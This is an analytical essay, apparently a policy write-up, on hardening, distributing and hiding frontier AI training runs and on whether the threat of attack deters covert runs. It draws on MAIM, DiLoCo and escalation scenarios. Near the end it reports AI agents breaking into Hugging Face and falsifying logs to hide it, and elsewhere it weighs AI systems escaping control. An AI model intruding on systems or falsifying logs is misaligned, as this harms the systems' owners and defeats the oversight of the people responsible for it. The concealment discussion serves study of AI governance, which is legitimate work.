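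Companies already operate data centers in old mines and bunkers, though most are small by AI standards. In Norway, Green Mountain uses a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger, with a capacity in the tens of megawatts. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, further north, has advertised room for about 200 MW, which would be enough for the example cluster. Both companies saved time by using existing underground spaces, and a government with a suitable mine or military tunnel could do the same.

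Both Norwegian sites use cold fjord water, which hints at how much cooling matters. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. If water carried the heat away from the example site and warmed by 10°C on the way through, the flow would have to be

150 MW ÷ (4.19 MJ per cubic metre per °C × 10°C) ≈ 3.6 cubic metres a second

That is about the flow of a small river, and a one-gigawatt site would need nearly seven times as much. Cooling towers use far less water because they evaporate it, but they have to stand in the open air. A developer can still bury a cluster, but cooling limits where they can dig. It also makes secrecy harder, because the heat has to leave the mountain somewhere.

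The claim about growth is stronger. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the power needs of the largest runs will grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. At the lower rate, a shelter that matched the largest above-ground cluster but opened three years after it would have about a tenth of the power of the largest cluster by then. This is a serious handicap in a race for the biggest cluster, but it matters less to a covert developer that believes 150 MW is enough.

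### Air defence and the Gulf's plans

The most specific plans for hardening come from the United Arab Emirates, after the Iranian attacks of March 2026. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and additional power and cooling systems for the planned 5-gigawatt campus. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. The first gigawatt will probably go ahead on its original site with some extra protection, and the rest will probably be spread over several locations.

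These plans are not final, and the reporting on them relies on anonymous sources. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Officials are also considering sites inside mountains, but these would be for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, and not specifically for large training runs. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

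Interceptors can stop most of an attack and still fail to protect a cluster. Suppose each drone has a 5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 64 percent for 20 drones and over 99 percent for 100. Even one may matter, as the near miss in Bahrain showed. Air defence is still useful because it forces the attacker to send more weapons, which takes longer to prepare and is harder to pass off as a limited act.

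Hendrycks and colleagues overstate the case if they mean that no defence works against hypersonic missiles. In May 2023, Ukraine used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal missile, which Russia describes as hypersonic. But the Kinzhal follows a fairly predictable path, and newer weapons that glide and turn at similar speeds should be harder to hit.

Distance also helps protect clusters. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, note that most American and Chinese data centers will lie within their own countries' borders, which they think offers some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Drones launched from abroad are probably less of a danger to a site in Kansas or Sichuan than the experience of the Gulf campuses suggests, because those campuses are within range of large numbers of cheap Iranian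 drones.

### What stays outside the shelter

Building a cluster inside a mountain protects the chips, but the power lines and cooling outlets remain exposed outside, where the staff also spend most of their lives. If an attack cut off the grid, the example cluster would need about 3,600 megawatt-hours a day from its own generators. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the cluster would burn about 900,000 litres of diesel a day.

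The last ten days of the run would take 9 million litres of fuel, which one large storage tank could hold, so a buried cluster with its own fuel might survive an attack on day 80 that only cut off outside power. It would need more than 40 million litres to finish after an attack on day 45. In both cases the generators would also need an air supply, an exhaust and a working cooling system, and an attacker could damage any of these without reaching the chips.

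Building a cluster under rock does not stop an insider. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, says attackers can also get in through suppliers. In 2024, hackers broke into the systems of Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment for data centers. Slow construction also gives a rival more time to sabotage the project before it opens.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

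The other approach is to avoid depending so heavily on any single site. This already works for cloud services. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) cites a research firm's finding that the war had affected only a handful of the region's 233 data centers by mid-March, and that companies had moved major workloads elsewhere. A training run is harder to spread out because it is a single job.

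When a run is split across sites, each site usually trains a full copy of the model on different examples, and the sites combine their corrections to the weights after every step, as the chips in a single cluster do. Each weight has one correction, so a model with a trillion weights produces about 2 terabytes of corrections at two bytes each. Computing a step takes about one second, but sending the corrections over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes another 160 seconds, so the 90-day run would take about 40 years.

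Adding chips to a run makes the problem worse because the chips then have to move more data each second, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains.

One solution is to build much faster links. In its study of a 10-gigawatt run, Epoch AI imagines 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites could then combine their corrections in under a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1 percent to the cost of construction.

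Nobody has built such a network, but companies have taken steps towards one. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they run short of power, because long links add complexity and points of failure.

### Training with rare exchanges

The other solution is for the sites to communicate less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), in 2023. All sites start with the same weights, which can be written θ. Each site then trains alone for H steps on its own examples, and site *m* ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites average their changes and update the shared model:

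new θ = θ + s × average of (θₘ − θ)

The number s sets how far the shared model moves. If s is 1, the new shared model is the average of the sites' models. Developers also add some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the model. Every site then loads the new weights and begins the next round.

With H = 500, the sites in the example would exchange data about every eight minutes instead of every second. Sending 2 terabytes would still take 160 seconds, which would add about a third to the running time if the sites paused training during each transfer. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, and compression can shrink the pieces.

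The weakness of distributed training is that the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys with a hill between them. Both make progress, but the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill. More sites and longer gaps between exchanges tend to waste more computation, though larger models seem to be less affected.

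Original DiLoCo also makes every site wait for the slowest, so losing one site would stall the rest. A Google team's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this problem by letting each group of chips train at its own speed. A central program called the syncer merges whichever updates arrive in time, and a group that fails can rejoin later. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when it could continue on the remaining healthy chips. Splitting the same chips into eight groups raised this to 80 percent.

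Those simulated failures were random and temporary, unlike the damage from missile strikes. The syncer would also be an obvious target, although a developer could presumably restart it elsewhere. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) doesn't require all sites to agree on one set of weights at each exchange. If an exchange fails, the sites' models mix less thoroughly, but training continues.

### The largest runs so far

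The largest published run of this type is Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights that took 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. It matched the quality of Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023. The example run would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 650 times as many.

INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was trained on scattered machines that worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest ordinary ones. Their computation had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for ordinary runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the groups behind these runs will assemble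 enough chips this decade.

This gap is due more to a lack of money than to the method. Most of these runs came from small companies that pooled other people's machines over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from large companies linking a few big data centers of their own. A government with 100,000 chips at five sites would be much more like the large companies, and it would not have to persuade strangers to contribute machines.

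It is less clear how much computation the method wastes. Epoch AI infers from published experiments that a developer using eight sites instead of one would need 1.5 times as much computation to get the same model. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo has matched ordinary training with up to eight copies of the model, but mostly on how well the models predict text, and that researchers have studied performance on practical tasks much less. The Google team has since reported comparable results on practical tasks too. All these results come from models with far fewer than a trillion weights.

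### The example run on five sites

Suppose the developer has divided its 100,000 chips equally among five sites, and the attack on day 80 destroys two of the sites. The other three have 60 percent of the original capacity, and each has a recent copy of the model. By the delay formula, the ten remaining days of work take 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 days, so the run finishes about 7 days late.

| Sites destroyed | Capacity left | Time to finish | Delay |
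|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 12.5 days | 2.5 days |
| 2 | 60% | 17 days | 7 days |
| 3 | 40% | 25 days | 15 days |
| 4 | 20% | 50 days | 40 days |

On these figures, an attacker that finds four of the five sites still causes a shorter delay than one that destroys a single large site whose owner has to refit an empty building. Every site also needs a copy of the model, so the developer automatically has copies in distant places.

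But the table assumes that splitting the run does not slow it. On the trend Epoch AI describes, five sites would need about 1.37 times as much computation as one, which would lengthen the run from 90 days to about 123. An attack on day 80 would then come with 43 days of work left, and if it knocked out two sites, the run would finish around day 152. With dedicated fibre and a 5 percent slowdown, the run would finish around day 104 after the same attack. Distribution over slow links could therefore delay the developer by a month even without an attack, and would give the rival another month to find the sites.

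The calculation also leaves out the staff. If the few engineers who understand the system worked at one of the destroyed sites, the remaining sites might keep running until something unusual broke, and then stop for much longer than a week.

The attacker could also strike again. If it destroyed two more sites five days after the first attack, the developer would by then have completed three of the ten remaining days' work. The other seven would take 35 days on its last site, so the run would finish on day 120. This is still only 30 days late, but one more strike could leave the developer with no cluster.

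Distribution probably helps much less against hackers. The sites run the same software and have to accept data from each other, so one flaw might let hackers into all five. A saboteur at one site could also corrupt the updates that site sends to the others.

### More sites, more signals

Splitting the run across several sites makes it harder to destroy but may make it easier to notice. Suppose a rival has a 20 percent chance of finding each site by day 80, and finding one doesn't help it find the others. If the project uses one site, the rival has a 20 percent chance of learning about it. If the project uses five, the rival has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one, but only a 26 percent chance of finding two or more and well below a 1 percent chance of finding all five.

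If instead finding one site always leads the rival to the others, through shared suppliers, staff or cables, the rival has a 67 percent chance of finding the whole project. The developer would then be safer with one site, unless each smaller site were much harder to find. The chance of finding each site would have to fall to about 4.4 percent to keep the overall risk at 20 percent.

Smaller sites are probably harder to recognise. Each of the five would draw about 30 MW, and the Modern War Institute article says that even a traditional data center can need more than 20 MW, so a rival might see all five in satellite images and have no reason to suspect them. But five sites also need more guards, technicians and contractors, any of whom might reveal the project.

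Fast links would make the project more conspicuous. Epoch AI assumes that builders would bury the fibre along major highways, which requires permits in several states. A government might use its own military cables, but few would have close to 6 petabits a second to spare. DiLoCo is easier to hide. With the almost 150-fold compression that Covenant-72B achieved, an exchange every eight minutes would average well under a gigabit a second. A commercial data center could easily have that much ordinary traffic.

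In the extreme case, a developer would spread training across thousands of tiny sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models sites that each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, are connected by household-speed internet, and train for about two years. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. The example cluster could do the same computation in about a month. The tiny sites also have too little memory for a model of the ideal size. The finished model would be only as good as one from an efficient run with about 7 percent of the example run's computation.

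Bombing thousands of server rooms would be nearly impossible, and the paper finds that monitoring internet traffic would probably fail to reveal the sites. Even if investigators found one, they might not be able to prove it was part of a larger run. But the developer would need so many chips that a registry of chip ownership might expose it, and whistleblowers would have two years to come forward. The paper notes that using fewer chips for longer reduces the number of visible sites but gives investigators more time.

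### Designs for covert and open projects

The table gives a rough judgement of which designs a secret project could use.

| Design | Main protection | Main weakness | Suits a covert run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with air defence | Stops small attacks | A large attack may get through | No, the defences attract attention |
| One new underground site | Protects the chips from most weapons | Power, cooling and years of digging | Probably not |
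| One site in an existing mine or tunnel | As above, with less digging | Power and cooling | Perhaps, at moderate size |
| A few large sites on dedicated fibre | Survives the loss of some sites | Shared software | No, unless the fibre already exists |
| A few medium sites using DiLoCo | Survives the loss of some sites | Slower training, shared software | Yes, if they pass as ordinary data centers |
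| Thousands of tiny sites | Almost no worthwhile targets | Very inefficient, many people involved | Yes, but for a much weaker model |

An open project can combine several of these protections, as the UAE may do, because it doesn't have to explain the interceptors or the tunnels. The UAE's experience also suggests that large sites rarely stay secret. The campus's location was not public, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show it. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base.

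A covert developer's best option may be to use existing data centers. A government could quietly take over part of each of five commercial sites that already have chips, power and customers, and train across them with DiLoCo. A rival would then have to prove what the machines were doing at five sites instead of one.

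## Whether the threat of attack would deter a covert run

A government would worry less about an attack if it could hide its run in five commercial data centers than if it needed a single giant site. A rival can still influence the government's decision whether to start the run through denial, which lowers its chance of getting the model, or through punishment, such as destroying power stations that have nothing to do with AI.

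According to MIRI, strategists often consider denial more stable and less escalatory than punishment, provided it is credible. But denial may not deter anyone unless it makes failure almost certain. An army can sometimes do that by defending a border well. It is much harder to do against a training run in another country, where the developer may have spare chips and a checkpoint saved in another city.

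### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, drew up seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet, drawing partly on Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. He applied them to MAIM in general and thought its red lines were the biggest problem. The table gives a rough judgement of whether a threat against a covert run would meet each condition.

| Condition | Does it hold for a covert run? |
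|---|---|
| The developer can't get what it wants without crossing the red line | Mostly, if the line is a large undeclared cluster; doubtful if it is recursion |
| The rival can monitor the line | Doubtful, since the developer hides the run to prevent this |
| The rival can communicate the line clearly | Yes for a limit on chips, only roughly for recursion |
| The developer believes the rival is able to attack effectively | Yes for delaying a run, doubtful for ending a project |
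| The developer believes the rival is willing to attack | Plausible for hacking, doubtful for missiles against a nuclear power |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | Only if discovery is very likely or the punishment severe |
| The developer's leaders respond to costs and benefits | Probably, though perhaps not in a crisis |

Monitoring is the obvious weak point, for the reasons Arnold gave in AI Frontiers. The two conditions about belief are less straightforward, because a rival can sometimes create a belief without having the ability to attack. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. A developer that half believed the claim might not trust its model with military work, which would make the run less valuable to it even if the code didn't exist.

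The willingness to attack is harder to fake than the ability. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training AI is currently a normal, legitimate activity, while firing missiles at data centers is not. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might take another one for a bluff. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but leaders deciding whether to start a run this year will judge the threat by current norms.

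A threat can deter even if nobody would carry it out deliberately. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth recalls the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. The leaders of a covert project might likewise doubt that anyone would choose to bomb them but still fear that a confrontation would escalate into an attack.

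The last condition assumes that the leaders who receive the threat control the project. That is likely for a secret government run, but less so where private companies lead. MIRI thinks a government might let its companies continue for fear that any interference would spoil its chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney also expect domestic politics to matter, since opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat as giving in to blackmail.

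### A simple model

The sixth condition is easier to judge with some arithmetic. Let *q* be the chance that a rival finds and stops the run, *G* the gain to the developer if the run succeeds, and *C* the cost to it if the rival stops the run. Staying out counts as zero. If the leaders care only about the average result, the threat deters them when

q × C > (1 − q) × G

or, put another way, when *q* is greater than G ÷ (G + C).

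Suppose success is worth 100 to the developer and a stopped run is worth −10, because the developer has wasted its money and revealed its intentions. Then the threat of attack would deter the developer only if *q*, the probability that the rival stops the run, exceeded 0.91 and the developer knew this.

A realistic *q* could easily be much lower, because the rival must find the run in time, decide to attack and succeed. If the chances of these are 70, 70 and 60 percent, *q* is about 0.3. The threat then deters only if *C* exceeds 233, more than twice the value of success.

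This is why a threat of denial tends to turn into a threat of punishment. If the rival attacks only the cluster, the developer can't lose much more than the cluster and the work on it. The rival can raise *C* just by threatening something else the developer values, whereas raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.91 requires better spies and more reliable weapons, which could take years. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. It argues that a delay in reaching world domination is too small a loss to deter a state, so MAIM would have to rely on broader attacks, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

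But the developer may not believe the larger threat. If it sees only a 50% chance that the rival would add the punishment after stopping the run, the punishment would have to inflict a loss of about 447 to raise the expected loss to 233.

The model's assumption that a stopped run is worthless also favors the attacker. If the developer kept a good checkpoint and still got half the value of success after an attack, it would not be deterred even if discovery and attack were certain, unless *C* exceeded 50.

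### Caution, fear of falling behind and fear of the AI

MIRI sees risk aversion as a point in MAIM's favour. Leaders may refuse a gamble that looks good on average if they are likely to lose a huge investment or start a conflict. Suppose they weigh every loss twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. With *C* at 10, the required *q* falls only from 0.91 to 0.83, because doubling a small loss still leaves it small. With *C* at 100, it falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Risk aversion therefore strengthens deterrence most when the developer already has a lot to lose, which again favours punishment.

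Fear of falling behind makes deterrence harder. If leaders expect to lose 100 by staying out while a rival gains dominance, success leaves them 200 better off than staying out. With *C* at 10, the *q* needed to deter them rises to 0.95. With *q* at 0.3, the *C* needed doubles to 467. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on states believing that a rival's superintelligence would be a disaster for them, since otherwise no state would bother to sabotage it. But the same belief makes each state harder to deter from building its own.

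The fear of losing control of the AI could matter more than either. Suppose the leaders think a successful run has a 20 percent chance of producing a system that escapes control, and that this would cost them 300. The average value of success falls from 100 to 20:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

With *C* at 10, the threat now works if *q* exceeds 0.67. If the leaders put the chance of losing control at 25 percent, the run has no expected value, and they have no reason to start it even without a threat. Judging from these invented numbers, persuading a rival's leaders that the AI is dangerous could achieve more than a moderate improvement in the ability to attack it. Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to make China more aware of the risks of racing.

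This effect is weaker if the leaders think someone else will build the dangerous system anyway, because staying out would not protect them from it and they might trust their own engineers more than a rival's.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation likely enough to deter a first strike, and find that AI lacks or may lack most of them. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether a threat to stop a training run also needs each feature.

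| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI projects | Needed to deter by denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress has no equivalent moment | Yes, at least roughly |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | A state may hide a project or its abilities | Yes |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Advanced AI could imitate another attacker | No |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Very likely | Unclear | No |
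| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Attacks on AI projects may fail | The attack has to succeed, though it isn't retaliation |
| Weapons stay under control | Accidental use is unlikely | The AI itself might escape control | No |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM stops projects before they become dangerous and so doesn't rest on retaliation, which answers two of these objections. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay added that the attribution objection seems to concern attacks by AI, whereas MAIM involves attacks on AI projects. A missile strike on a data center is fairly easy to trace. The commenter also saw no general reason why a state whose project had been sabotaged could not sabotage its rival's in return. That seems correct, though the state with the weaker project has less to lose from such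 an exchange.

The same reader did accept that poor visibility and uncertain attacks make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

Giving up retaliation also makes the reliability of the attack more important. If an aggressor would lose 10,000 units of value in a nuclear war and gain 100 from victory, a chance of retaliation of about 1 percent is enough to deter it. A state that threatens only to stop a training run doesn't have this margin for failure, because the developer would lose much less. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its theoretical assumptions were under strain. This was probably because the potential losses were so large, so it is doubtful evidence that MAIM would tolerate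 similar strain.

Control is the only difference between nuclear weapons and advanced AI that might help MAIM. A state can keep nuclear missiles for decades without much fear that they will launch without orders. If it can't be as confident of controlling an advanced AI system, it has a reason for restraint that nuclear powers never had.

### Vague red lines and small steps

MIRI worries about a gradual approach to a red line, which strategists call salami slicing. In Delaney's version, the United States slowly adds computing capacity and enlarges its training runs, so that no single increase prompts China to intervene. MIRI adds that AI's contribution to AI research also grows smoothly. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, for example, and it is hard to say why a war should start at 3 times but not at 2.5.

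Hendrycks and Khoja think vague lines can deter, and they expect states to clarify them through continuing talks. They compare such lines to legal terms like "reasonable", which constrain people without setting an exact limit. By contrast, they consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile. A fixed limit on computation could have the same weakness, because a developer could stop just below it and improve its algorithms.

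But courts decide what "reasonable" means and both parties have to accept the ruling, whereas two rival governments have no such court. Hendrycks and Khoja's other example, that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, is also weaker than it looks. Even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter a state from blacking out the United States in peacetime, because no state has much to gain from doing so, but the gain from superintelligence might be enormous.

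Delaney offers a closer comparison in Russia's incursions into NATO airspace. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew there would be no response. The incursions have continued, so the vague threat seems to restrain Russia without stopping them.

In the model, taking small steps may not help the developer. Suppose a project has twenty steps, each worth 5. If a rival's attack would cause the developer a loss of 10, a 33 percent chance of attack is enough to deter the next step. If the attack would also destroy earlier progress worth 50, a chance of about 8 percent is enough. A vague threat could therefore become more effective as the project grew.

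But the rival would also have to risk a war over a step that gives its opponent an advantage of only 5, and the developer knows this. The actual chance of attack may therefore be far below 8 percent, and each step that goes unanswered gives the developer more reason to think so. A vague line can deter if the rival is willing to respond to a small violation. If it isn't, a more precise line would help only by making it embarrassing for the rival to break its word.

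Delaney suggests that early, limited attacks could show what a rival will not tolerate, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. China might begin with hacking and minor sabotage, leaving time to negotiate before anything worse happened. This makes sense against a publicly known project that will last for years. In the example run, the developer would learn from a warning attack that its run had been discovered. It could then move its checkpoints or finish early, and by day 80 the rival would have no time for a second attempt before the run ended.

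States can draw a clearer line against hiding a large cluster than against making a model slightly better. The reader who defended MAIM suggested that a state could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data center. States could make the same threat against any undeclared cluster above a certain size. This would work best if they had first agreed to declare their clusters, because companies keep many things secret for ordinary commercial reasons.

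### Whether giving up costs as much as being stopped

Rehman and colleagues object that halting a project has "essentially the same costs" as losing it. If this is literally true, *C* is zero in the model. The required *q* is then 1, so a threat of denial can deter only if success is impossible.

The objection is strongest for a state that cares only about superintelligence. Other states would save the price of the cluster by giving up the covert run, and would avoid being exposed as cheats. They might also keep most of their AI industry, because a state that complies can still train and sell ordinary models if the threat covers only recursion. It would lose that business if an attack destroyed its chips.

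The model also illustrates Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that the threat could steer a determined developer towards safer methods. Suppose a developer can choose between recursion, worth 100, and slower research under human supervision, worth 60. Without any threat, it would choose recursion. But if a rival has a 60 percent chance of stopping recursion and, because it objects less to supervised research, only a 10 percent chance of stopping that, then with *C* at 10, recursion is worth 34 on average and the slower method 53. The developer would still go ahead with the project, but would use the slower, supervised method.

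The threat of attack can push a developer toward the safer method only if the rival can tell from outside which method the developer is using. If the rival would attack any large hidden cluster, the developer gains no protection by choosing the safer method. The developer might even hurry, or skip safety tests that would involve more people and make the secret harder to keep.

In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage slowed both countries' projects but stopped neither. This is some evidence that sabotage slows a rival but doesn't deter one, though a few games played by experts can't settle either point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as historical precedents the sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. None of those three governments gave up because of the sabotage either. North Korea had already tested a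 nuclear weapon before the reported cyberattacks, and it tested more afterwards. But a list of sabotaged programmes leaves out any that a government never started because it feared sabotage.

A state could be more willing to give up a covert run if its rival held back too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas in a race each state speeds up to stay ahead. Delaney similarly expects that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects.

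Mutual restraint also makes cheating more tempting, since a secret run has a better chance of winning while the other side waits. The cheat risks losing its rival's restraint only once the run is discovered. Reciprocity therefore adds to *C* but does not raise *q*, which still depends on finding the run and having a reliable way to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-driven improvements in monitoring and security could eventually make projects very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable".

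## How an attack could escalate

The attacker may intend a single limited attack, but whether the conflict escalates depends on how the victim responds. Suppose the attack on day 80 of the example run succeeds. On day 81, the developer's government has lost $3 billion worth of chips, may not know for certain who was responsible, and must choose a response without knowing whether a second attack is coming.

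### Retaliation in kind and against other targets

The government could respond by disabling one of the rival's own clusters, which would look proportionate. How much this would hurt the rival depends on why it attacked. If it feared falling behind, it would lose the advantage it gained by attacking. If it feared losing control of AI, it may not mind much, because it would consider stopping both runs safer than stopping one.

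If the attacker has few clusters or protects them well, the government that lost its training run might retaliate against power stations, satellites or the hackers' headquarters instead. In July 2026, Iran attacked Amazon's sites in Bahrain and presented this as its answer to an American strike on a nuclear power plant, although the target was of a different kind and in a third country. Retaliation for a lost training run could likewise extend to the attacker's allies that host data centers or make chips.

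Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with many different tools, so that no attacker expects to go unpunished. This makes the threat of retaliation more believable, but if deterrence fails, the attacker can't predict where the response will fall and may prepare for the worst.

A victim might also never identify the hackers, saboteurs or assassins behind an attack. A government under pressure to respond could then punish the wrong country. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's criticism of MAIM, discusses this problem in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

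### Where nuclear weapons come in

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on American or allied civilians, infrastructure or nuclear forces. The passage doesn't specify the means of attack, so a cyberattack could qualify. Wildeford and Delaney read the review as a threat to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, though the text is less specific than that. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

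The loss of one data center would hardly count as an extreme circumstance, but the collapse of a regional power grid might. Hackers who attacked a cluster's electricity supply could cause such a collapse by accident.

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and repeated this in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. But in its 2024 report on China's military, the US Defense Department judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. For lesser attacks, China's stated policy is that it will counterattack. Neither country's doctrine specifies how it would respond to an attack on a training cluster, so an attacker would have to guess.

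James Fearon's essay in the same collection gives some reason to expect restraint. He argues that AGI will not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation, because nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect critical systems from networks. In his view, even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and let hostile actors undermine whole societies.

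If Fearon is right, both governments have strong reasons to stop short of general war. But this could make limited attacks more tempting, because each side would expect the other to hold back. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. It is one reason to take sabotage between nuclear powers seriously even if a nuclear exchange is very unlikely.

### Misread intrusions

Hackers need much the same access to spy on a network as to damage it. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had entered the networks of American infrastructure operators so that it could disrupt their operations in a crisis. The agencies ruled out ordinary spying partly because the targets had little intelligence value. A training cluster is worth both stealing from and disabling, so the choice of target would not show which the hackers intended.

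An accident at the wrong moment can make spying look like sabotage. Imagine that a developer finds foreign malware in its cluster and puts the chance that it is there for sabotage at 10 percent. The cooling fails in the same week. If saboteurs would cause such a failure half the time, and ordinary faults would cause one in 2 percent of weeks, the chance of sabotage rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74 percent

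A government that retaliated on this evidence would be answering an accident about one time in four.

AI can also introduce mistakes. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN story about American special operations analysts who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East that spring. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources and the Pentagon declined to comment, so the details are uncertain. A false report about what 100,000 chips were computing might be harder to refute than one about a ship's cargo.

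The intruder may also be an AI system that nobody ordered to attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American AI agents turned up inside a Chinese training cluster, Beijing would have good reason to suspect Washington. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to establish who was behind the attack.

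### Attacking early and finishing early

A state that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act. Let *p* be the chance that a suspicious project is dangerous, *D* the harm the attacker expects from it, and *W* the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war. An attack has a chance s₁ of working now and s₂ after the state has confirmed its suspicion. If confirmation always gives the right answer, attacking at once looks better than waiting when

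D ÷ W > (1 − p) ÷ (p × (s₁ − s₂))

Suppose *p* is 30 percent and waiting reduces the chance of success from 60 to 40 percent. The state would attack without confirmation only if it thought the harm was at least about 12 times the cost. If waiting reduced the chance of success to 10 percent, the threshold would fall to about 5.6 times the cost, below which an unconfirmed attack is not worthwhile at all. In both cases, 7 out of 10 unconfirmed attacks would hit a harmless project.

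*D* depends on what leaders believe about AI. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined such beliefs in the main study of this danger, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They set out variables that shape the pressure for preventive war, then considered how each applies to AGI. They later revised the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their work relies on structured reasoning because there has been no war over AGI from which to estimate a rate.

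Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary in his newsletter, Import AI, is that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Telling leaders how much AI could change the world might make them more willing to attack, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. The dilemma is less severe if advisers also explain how little an attack might achieve, which lowers s₁, and how easily the state's own project could go wrong.

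Mueller likewise distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders think it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

If the developer suspects an attack and finishes the training run early, s₂ falls almost to zero. The rival then has more reason to attack on unconfirmed evidence, which gives the developer more reason to hurry.

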